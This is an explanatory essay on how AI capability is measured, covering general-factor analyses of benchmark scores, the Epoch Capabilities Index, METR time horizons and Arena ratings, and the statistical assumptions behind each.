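In *Defining intelligence* (2024), Gignac and Szodorai count success as evidence of intelligence only if the task is new to the test-taker. They class success at a practised task as achievement or expertise, and they thought most of what AI systems had shown by 2024 fell into this class. A puzzle can therefore measure intelligence in a person who has never seen one like it and expertise in a model that trained on thousands. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions to detect when a model's success depends on such training. Newer benchmarks go further by using unfamiliar tasks, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra,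 scored 100% on these games with the adapter.

These criticisms don't settle whether the definition needs measurement invariance. If it is only a list of things an AGI must be able to do, it doesn't, because a system meets the definition by doing everything on the list, however it works inside. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to know whether AI systems have the underlying abilities that people have. The theory's evidence that certain tasks reflect one ability comes from the way people's scores vary together, and nobody can assume that models' scores vary together in the same way. Using a partial score to draw conclusions about tasks outside the list requires the same assumption.

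### Does a scoring conflict make comparison impossible?

In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) concludes that human theories of intelligence are fundamentally incompatible with language models. Reddy gave models questions based on one such theory, Cattell–Horn–Carroll, and scored each answer twice, once by whether it exactly matched the expected answer and once by having a language model judge whether it contained the right idea. Over 1,800 answers, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.175.

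Eight models all scored 100% by exact match on 50 general-knowledge questions, but the judge gave them between 25% and 62%. Reddy calculates the probability of eight perfect scores as (1/2⁵⁰)⁸, or about 1 in 10¹²⁰, and calls this an impossibility theorem.

The calculation assumes that the models answered by tossing a coin. If the questions were so easy that each model had a 99.9% chance of knowing each answer, the probability of eight perfect scores would be 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%.

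The judge's low marks need explaining, because an answer that exactly matches the expected one should contain the right idea. The most likely explanation is a scoring mistake. Reddy's own example shows the opposite pattern, in which a model answers "Paris" in a long sentence, fails the exact match and gets full marks from the judge. Under the published instructions, the judge also gives 1.0 to both correct and incorrect answers. That may be a misprint, and it wouldn't explain low marks, but it is another reason to check the scoring before drawing conclusions about intelligence.

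The results for the other abilities are easier to explain. For reasoning about new problems, the two scores had a correlation of 0.685. In quantitative reasoning, GPT-5 scored 97% with the judge and 28% by exact match, as one would expect if exact matching penalised correct answers for their wording.

Reddy used human averages to convert scores into IQs but did not compare people's and models' answers item by item. The data are evidence against this scoring procedure, but they would not show that people and models can't be compared, even if the two scoring methods really did conflict.

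### People and models on four scales

Many people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't represent both facts, because it would rank one group above the other.

An extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index from late August 2026 deals with this by using four scales. It treats nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models. Each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has a difficulty and four weights that determine how much each ability counts. The builders named the scales after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

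| Scale | Typical benchmarks | Where the best models stood |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long practical tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unknown, because nobody had run the main tests on recent models |

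The builders' single-scale version left out eight benchmarks that people find easy. The four-scale version keeps them, and the puzzles among them largely define its first scale, fluid intelligence. A puzzle that people solve and models don't looks biased towards people if there is only one scale, but with four scales the same result can be described as people having more fluid intelligence. The second description is more useful because the four-scale version was much better than a single scale at predicting scores that the builders had held back.

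But the calculation gives each benchmark the same difficulty and weights for people as for models, which assumes measurement invariance. The builders had only total scores, so they couldn't test this assumption item by item, and they had those scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. At first, repeated runs produced different sets of scales, so the builders had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models ranked lower than average people in fluid intelligence. The scales show clearly that people and models have different strengths, but they don't establish how far apart the two are. The scales also predate GPT-6 Astra.

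### Comparing models only with one another

An exam written for people might rank models correctly even if their scores don't mean what a person's would, just as a stretched tape measure gets everyone's height wrong but still shows who is taller. Someone choosing between two models may need only the ranking, and may not care how either compares with a person.

Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models well. They cite work in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks and found that the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed the same. However, they add that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and competing companies train on different data.

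A test is no use for comparing models if it favors some of them over others. MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose model A gets 90% in law and 60% in chemistry, while model B gets 70% and 90%. Over all these questions, A wins by 86% to 73%. If the two subjects counted equally, B would win by 80% to 75%. A company could move B up the ranking by giving it extra training in law, but few people would say that this had made B more intelligent.

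A single question can also work differently in different models. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) describes a physics question that two of Google's Gemini models answered correctly in all 30 attempts. GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong answer 93% of the time. Adding five similar questions to the test would put GPT-5.2 further behind, even though its grasp of the rest of physics would be the same.

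The language of the test matters as well. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' answers to English questions with their answers to translations. On average, 48% of the items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, became significantly easier or harder in translation, as did 32% of those in MMLU. Across both benchmarks, the typical shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Someone choosing a model for Swahili speakers should therefore test it in Swahili. The English ranking may still hold for them, since a question that becomes harder for every model needn't change the models' order.

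## Whether there is one general ability behind the scores

People with large vocabularies also tend to have good memories and to be good at picturing how a shape looks from another side. Spearman proposed a general ability in 1904 after finding that scores on quite different mental tests all correlate positively, and later researchers found the same in many countries. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac write in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that two mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Among the 591 language models they studied, the average correlation was 0.73. Models that did well at school arithmetic, for example, usually also did well on questions about European history.

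One explanation is that each model has some level of a single general ability, which it uses on every test. If so, we could mostly describe how good a model is with one number.

### Extracting a general factor

Suppose 100 models take four tests. A researcher first rescales each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 4. The researcher then adds up each model's four scores, giving each test a weight, and looks for the weights that spread the models out the most. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, or larger weights would always win.) This weighted sum is the first principal component. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, the best weights are equal, and the component accounts for this share of the total variance:

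(1 + (number of tests − 1) × r) / number of tests

With r = 0.5, the first component explains 62.5% of the variance for four tests and 54% for twelve. For four unrelated tests, it still explains 25%, so the percentage means little unless we know the number of tests. The second component is the weighted sum of scores that explains the most remaining variance while being uncorrelated with the first.

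Factor analysis is a related method that assumes each score is the general factor multiplied by that test's loading, plus a remainder specific to that test, which includes random error. The loading measures how strongly the test depends on the factor, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If four tests all correlate at 0.5, each has a loading of 0.71, and the factor accounts for 50% of the total variance. The first component accounts for 62.5% of the variance in the same data because it also includes some of what is specific to each test.

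### One common cause or many small ones

Spearman thought that the general factor, which psychologists call g, was something real in each person, a kind of mental energy. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes the statistical regularity, that one dimension summarises most of the differences in test scores, from Spearman's explanation, that a single capacity causes those differences. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the regularity can occur without any such capacity.

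Suppose that thinking depends on 1,000 small abilities, and that having one of them makes a person no more likely to have any other. Each test draws on a random half of them, and a person's score is the number of those 500 that the person has. Any two tests share about 250 abilities. If each ability contributes a variance of v, each test has a variance of 500v. The two tests vary together only because of the abilities they share, so their covariance is about 250v and their correlation is about 250v / 500v = 0.5.

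This imaginary world has no general ability, yet every pair of tests correlates at about 0.5, and the first component of twelve tests explains about 54% of the variance. Tests can also differ in breadth. If one draws on 64% of the small abilities and another on 36%, they correlate at √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48. Spearman's theory predicts the same correlation for two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6. If both theories predict the same correlations, we can't use those correlations to determine which is right.

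The total number of small abilities a person has in Thomson's world could be called a general ability. That total correlates with each of the original tests at 0.71, the same as the loading in Spearman's theory. But more of Spearman's g would raise a person's scores on every test, whereas learning one of Thomson's small abilities would raise only the scores on tests that use it, by one point each.

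Benchmarks overlap much as Thomson's tests do. Almost all require a model to understand written instructions and answer in a form the scoring software accepts, and many require some arithmetic. Benchmark scores would therefore probably correlate to some extent even if models had no general ability.

### What researchers found in models

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and removed near-duplicates. They expected four broad abilities beneath the general one, as in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but the analysis gave impossible values for that structure. The structure they accepted has a strong general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading.

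Ilić and Gignac suggest that models' scores correlate more strongly than people's partly because models don't get tired, so testers can ask them thousands of questions, which reduces random error. The tests they used were also more alike than those in a full human intelligence test, and none measured spatial skills. They leave open whether the general factor they found reflects intelligence or only achievement at practised tasks.

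Other researchers used different models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed scores published by Artificial Analysis. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used its own set of 44 tasks, from summarising news to answering medical questions. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers benchmarks created since 2023. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used 19 short reasoning tasks, such as recognising sarcasm. Kearns also describes the first study of this kind, in which Burnell and colleagues (2023) identified three factors, comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. These factors fitted the scores poorly, as Burnell and colleagues had expected with so few models.

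| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | Factor analysis | Three factors, the largest with 33% of the variance they share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | A general factor with 66% of the variance, and a weaker one |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis | Eight factors |
| Kearns, standard analysis | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis | Five factors, the largest with 72% of the variance they share |
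| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Created since 2023 | Principal components | A first component with about half the variance, and a possible second |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | A first component with 90% of the variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor with 75% of the variance |

Most of these studies found one dominant dimension. In Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks, scores correlate only a little more strongly within a category, such as mathematics or coding, than across categories. The median rank correlation is 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. These figures are rough, since some pairs have only a few models in common.

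### Why the number of factors varies

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for deciding which to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps any factor that accounts for more variance than a single test does. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it is larger than nearly all of those found in randomly shuffled scores. When Krakauer analysed nine models on six benchmarks, the second component accounted for as much variance as 1.49 tests, so Kaiser's rule would have kept it. But randomly shuffled scores produced a second component at least that large 65% of the time. Maimon and colleagues kept eight factors, using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors account for 85% of the variance. They say they do not claim that eight is the one correct number.

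Researchers who agree on the number of dimensions can still describe them differently. Suppose each model has a general level G and a leaning D towards mathematics, so that it scores G + D in mathematics and G − D in language. We could describe the models by their general ability and their leaning, or by a mathematical ability and a verbal ability, which are positively correlated if G varies more than D. Both descriptions fit the scores exactly, and statisticians call switching between them a rotation. A study that reports several separate skills may therefore have found the same pattern as one that reports a general factor plus some leanings.

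The result also depends on which models are tested, because factor analysis detects only abilities in which they differ. The ADeLe Team, researchers who developed their own way of profiling models, points out that an ability nearly all models share, or nearly all lack, will not show up as a factor. For example, every leading model can write grammatical English, so a factor analysis of those models would find no factor for grammar, although they need it for almost everything they do. Finding one factor therefore doesn't mean that models have only one ability.

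A good fit is weak evidence for a structure if other structures would fit equally well. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using over 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. They preferred a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. But when they assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures could still fit well. The general factor stayed much the same whichever questions they sampled, so the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for the smaller factors.

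### What is left after the first dimension

Epoch AI's second component gives high weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to tests of video, vision and very hard mathematics. Greg Burnham, who did the analysis, couldn't see what these had in common until a colleague told him, "it's Claude", and he named the component "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

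The second component shows where a model did better or worse than its general level would predict, so the negative weights don't mean that Claude models were bad at mathematics. When the first component gives every test a positive weight, the second must have weights of both signs, because the method requires the two to be uncorrelated. The second component was only borderline statistically significant, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding and multi-step work. A similar pattern appeared in autumn 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra on software engineering but trailed it on Epoch's overall index.

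Krakauer also removed the first component from scores on five tests, covering school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming, graduate-level science and general knowledge, and correlated what remained. Most of the correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer concludes that models trade one skill for another, for instance knowledge for coding. But the calculation would produce negative correlations even without trade-offs. The first component gives the five tests nearly equal weights, so what is left of a model's five scores adds up to about zero. If one remainder is positive, the others must add up to a negative number, and the average correlation has to be close to −0.25.

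### Newer models are better at everything

Scores on different benchmarks can correlate because of when the models were released, just as shoe size correlates with arithmetic skill among schoolchildren because both increase with age. A model from 2025 will do better than one from 2019 on almost any test. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose results span many years therefore correlate more strongly with one another.

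To remove this effect, Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each of the five benchmarks had risen over time, then analysed only how far each model was above or below the trend. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive. Release date therefore explains part of the general factor but probably not most of it. The 77% is rough because it comes from 19 models and assumes that scores rise at a constant rate.

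Krakauer also compared models released at about the same time, using four of the benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets this as the rise and fall of a general factor. At first all the companies built larger models in much the same way, and later they specialised, for example by training models to reason at length before answering.

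The last figure can't support this reading. If four models had random, unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would still account for about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test. The fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, but those figures come from only eight and seven models. The later models also scored higher, and when scores are close together near the top of a test, more of the differences between them are due to chance. That would weaken the correlations even if no company had specialised. When Krakauer pooled models from all periods, the first component still accounted for more than 90% of the variance in the four benchmarks.

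### Taking out size

The size of a language model is usually given as its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size correlates at 0.54 with the general factor, so it accounts for about 29% of its variation. Hardy and colleagues also found that the general factor rises steadily with size. The general factor may therefore be mostly an indirect measure of the number of parameters.

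Kearns tested this by estimating how well a model of each size should do on each task, then correlating only the differences between actual scores and those estimates. The average correlation among the 19 reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. This suggests that size explains some of the positive manifold but leaves a substantial part unexplained.

Kearns then built model size into the factor analysis. In this "structured capabilities model", size influences several abilities, which produce the scores, with some error. Kearns also converted the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for the slower progress that language models make near 0% and 100%. The standard analysis had one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance, whereas the three largest factors in the new analysis accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor had been a proxy for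 model size.

But Kearns also ran a version that converted the scores and left out size, and its factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Including size therefore made almost no difference to the split. Converting the scores may have caused the split, or the analysis may have settled on a different rotation. All three of the new factors also still correlate with size, so the model doesn't isolate abilities independent of size.

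A better way to judge the structured model is by how well it predicts new scores. Kearns hid one task at a time, estimated each language model's abilities from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of results on the hidden task to predict the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for a method based on principal components. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Predictions from the number of parameters alone had a much larger error, 3.56, so a language model's scores on other tasks contain useful information that its size does not.

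It isn't clear that researchers should remove the effect of size. If larger models score higher because they have more general ability, subtracting the effect of size also subtracts some of that ability. Similarly, if students' scores on French tests correlate less after we adjust for years of study, we wouldn't conclude that the students lack a general command of French. The remaining correlation of 0.48 is also hard to interpret, because models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text, which could explain some of it.

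### Shared data and copied models

Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. This overlap alone can't explain the positive manifold, because something all models share doesn't make some of them better than others, but it could help to explain it if some models learn more from the text than others. A model that has learned more would be able to answer more questions about history and chemistry and solve equations in more ways. This would be similar to Thomson's account, in which people with more of the small abilities do better on most tests. None of these studies measured how much each model learned from its training text, so they can't test this explanation directly.

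A separate problem, Hardy and colleagues point out, is that many entries on public leaderboards are modified versions of a few original models. Suppose a leaderboard lists 50 versions of one strong model and 50 of one weak model. Any two benchmarks that the strong model is better at will correlate almost perfectly, but the evidence comes from two models rather than 100. Ilić and Gignac got similar results after removing different numbers of near-duplicates, but in their strictest sample they identified duplicates by similar names and equal size, so versions of the same original with different names could have remained.

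### Companies that improve everything at once

The scores could also rise together because companies improve many separate abilities at once. Burnham calls this the "contingent" world, in which customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for work on each ability. The alternative is the "deep" world, in which improving a single underlying ability makes the model better at everything.

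AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word, yet they overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding apparently didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

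Hardy and colleagues offer further evidence that developers can raise one skill without raising the others. Models prepared for conversation with a standard chat format followed precise instructions much better than their general level predicted, but did worse than predicted on a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles, such as murder mysteries. The study controlled for each model's size and submitter, but it compared existing models rather than running an experiment. Developers who use the chat format may therefore differ from others in ways the study did not account for.

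Burnham suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for and checking whether its scores correlate with the general dimension. A strong correlation would be evidence for the deep world, in which one general ability lies behind the scores. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make models look less general than they are.

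### A general score without a general ability

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes evaluating how well models perform across many tasks without assuming that an inner trait called intelligence produces the results. It gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer can train and test the robot on all three without first deciding whether athletic intelligence exists.

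A strong general factor is enough to make this kind of evaluation useful, because it helps predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others of the same kind. It does this equally well whether the cause is one ability, many overlapping ones, or a company that improves everything at once. Dhar and colleagues go further and say that intelligence is not what enables general performance. But being able to measure breadth without assuming an inner trait isn't evidence that there is no such trait.

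The predictions are also less exact than a figure such as 66% suggests. The typical spread of scores on one of Ilić and Gignac's tests was about 20 percentage points. If the general factor accounts for 66% of the variance, 34% remains, so a prediction from that factor alone would typically miss by √0.34 × 20, or about 12 points. This is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but the leading models' scores are often much less than 12 points apart. Hardy and colleagues ranked models by an estimate of the general factor that allowed for size and other influences. Their ranking was broadly similar to the leaderboard's, but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% of theirs.

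Predictions are even riskier for a kind of test the original set left out. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual puzzle test based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. Psychologists regard such puzzles as one of the best measures of general intelligence in people. The models' scores correlated at only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks, though with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from clearly negative to fairly strongly positive. Relative to people, the models also did much better on a written version of the puzzles than on the pictures, so some models may have had more trouble seeing the patterns than working them out.

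## How much better one model is than another

Lee reports that in autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Each model leads the next by 2 points. If these gaps stand for equal differences in capability, the index is an interval scale like Celsius. Otherwise, it only shows which model is better. Many common claims about AI, such as that progress is speeding up or that GPT-5 was a smaller step than GPT-4, can't be tested with a ranking alone.

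### Scores without a unit

Suppose a model solves 30% of the 300 mathematics problems on a test, and a newer model solves 50%, which is 60 more problems. The score rises by 20 points whether those 60 problems require many different ideas or all depend on one technique that the older model lacked.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability "has no good y-axis", meaning no scale on which one more unit is always the same amount of improvement. To get such a scale from a test, we would have to convert the score into the ability the test measures, and then that ability into what we care about. The first conversion is easy for running, because a 100-metre time gives a speed, so someone who takes 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. The second is harder if we care about football, because speed is only part of the game and a player who runs 10% faster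 is not 10% better.

A system's value can also depend on its success rate in very different ways. An autopilot that is right 98% of the time is useless, and nearly all its value comes from the last fraction of a percent. A system that made a scientific breakthrough on 1% of its attempts would already be extremely valuable. A higher score therefore still makes it more likely that a model is better, but the gap between two scores is less reliable evidence of how much better it is.

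### Joining benchmarks into one scale

A single benchmark separates models only within a narrow range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a longer scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that every score follows the Rasch model's formula, with one extra factor, α:

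score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models of different capability. σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1, models that score 27%, 50% and 88% on it have capabilities of about −1, 0 and 2. If the strongest of them scores 27% on another benchmark with the same α, that benchmark must have a difficulty of 3. A new model that scores 50% on the second benchmark has a capability of 3, so it is 4 units above the weakest model, even though the two weren't tested on the same benchmark. Real scores aren't this consistent, so a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that fit all of them most closely.

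The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius scale. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The index could still be an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability.

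### The curve determines the distances

Epoch AI describes the index as linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The formula alone can't establish this, because σ determines how far apart two index scores are. Michell's rescaling of the Rasch model also works here. It turns equal gaps into growing ones but leaves every predicted score unchanged. If a company released models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 a year apart, its progress would look steady on the original scale but would speed up on the new one.

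Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The S-curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line for 86.8%, and they found that both predicted held-back scores about equally well. Yet the two can give different distances between models. On the benchmark above, the S-curve makes the step from 88% to 98% almost as large as the step from 50% to 88%, while the straight line makes it about a quarter as large. The full index reduces these differences, because harder benchmarks can separate two models that are both near the top of an easier one. Lewis expects the broad trend to look much the same with either curve. Small gaps, such as those between Astra, Fable and Sol, are more likely to depend on which curve is used.

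Both curves also assume that all benchmarks have the same shape, except for shifts and stretches. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles and science questions should share a shape. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models. The index is already close to a ranking, since its values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks. But ranks are a poor measure of progress, because a company could move up a hundred places by releasing one improvement in a hundred small steps.

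An analysis that went back before 2023 estimated GPT-3's capability at 1.01, GPT-4's at 1.62 and GPT-5's at 2.61, so the step to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the step to GPT-4. This was surprising because many people had found GPT-5 the less impressive step. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the change feel smaller, or that sparse data may have made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis thinks the sizes of the gaps came from the modelling assumptions. If we take the logarithm of the three capabilities and adjust the curve to match, the steps become almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.48, and the predicted scores don't change.

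As with Michell's rods, we can make only some of these comparisons from order alone. OpenAI's o1 falls between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is larger than the step from GPT-4 to o1. But we can't tell from the order whether the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

### Measuring tasks by the clock

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses time, a familiar unit, to measure models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person with relevant expertise takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly share the resulting chart of progress.

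METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve, which METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same formula as Epoch's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures or estimates difficulty in human time, while Epoch infers it from the models' scores.

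Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 719 minutes, or about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, was about 70 minutes. These two horizons imply a β of about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about a third. For a 24-hour task, the curve predicts a success rate of about 40%.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, not to how long the model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a regular employee might need much less time. Most of the tasks involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The 50% success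 rate is an average, and a model's chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Minutes or doublings

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5. They give very different impressions of how large the step was:

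| Measure | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 293 minutes | 719 minutes | 426 | 1.3 |
| 80% horizon | 49 minutes | 70 minutes | 21 | 0.5 |

If each extra minute of time horizon represents the same gain in capability, the 426-minute gap between these models is larger than all earlier progress, from zero to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds it absurd that one version update could outweigh everything since the first computers. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the gap is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 14 from a one-second horizon to that of Opus 4.5.

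Any quantity that keeps doubling leads to the same oddity, because each doubling adds as much as everything before it. Lewis suggests that the doublings may partly reflect how people work. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A mathematics student might take an hour to finish an exam question that would take a beginner months of study, but we wouldn't usually call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. If this is right, doubling the horizon may correspond to a fixed increase in ability. But someone who wants to know how much work they can give a model may still prefer to measure the horizon in hours.

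The length of a task in hours depends on who does it. Lewis notes that METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks from METR's own code. If every contractor were twice as fast on every task, all the horizons would halve and their doubling time would stay the same. But if the speedup were greater on long tasks than on short ones, the doubling time would change too.

### How firm the hours are

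METR estimates Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval from about 5 hours to more than 60. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she does not take the 12-hour figure literally. The benchmark has few very long tasks, and METR has had to guess how long many of them take. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

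METR's note shows how much the result depends on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently:

- Replacing the S-curve with other plausible curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and can double their 80% horizons.
- Leaving out the tasks that METR has published lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. The model did especially well on a few of them.
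- Correcting for errors in the human times might lower it by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of this estimate.

A model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. In one check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6, which had failed some very short tasks, succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve fitted to the original data had to slope gently to allow for the failures on easy tasks, which kept it above 50% for longer. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply and reach 50% sooner.

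The choice of tasks also affects comparisons between models. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. The ratio of GPT-5's estimated horizon to GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the version of GPT-4.

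Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in these times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which might change the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

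In November 2026, METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Designing a good test might take people days, but that wouldn't explain why models do worse at it than at a programming job that takes people just as long.

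### Ratings from contests

Arena's ratings do have a meaningful unit. In the Bradley–Terry model, on which such ratings rest, each player has a strength:

chance that A beats B = A's strength/(A's strength + B's strength)

A player with twice the strength has twice the odds of winning against any opponent, and a player with zero strength always loses. Strength is therefore measured on a ratio scale. An Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means ten times the strength. Gemini 4 Neon leads Claude Fable 5.2 by ten points on Arena, so it has about 6% more strength.

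Contests can also provide evidence about the shape of the curve. Lewis recounts that chess ratings once used a normal distribution of performance, which predicted too few upsets by weak players. The logistic curve matched the results better, so it replaced the normal distribution. The same test is harder with AI benchmarks, because the curves differ most near 0% and 100%, where scores provide little information.

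But the odds that one model beats another don't measure how much more skilled it is. If voters prefer model A's answer to model B's 60% of the time, A leads by about 70 points. If each voter instead compared 21 pairs of answers and voted for the model that won more of them, A would win about 83% of the votes and its lead would grow to about 270 points, although neither model had changed. Lewis notes that the better tennis player wins more reliably than the better football team, so rating gaps in the two sports don't show how unequal the players are.

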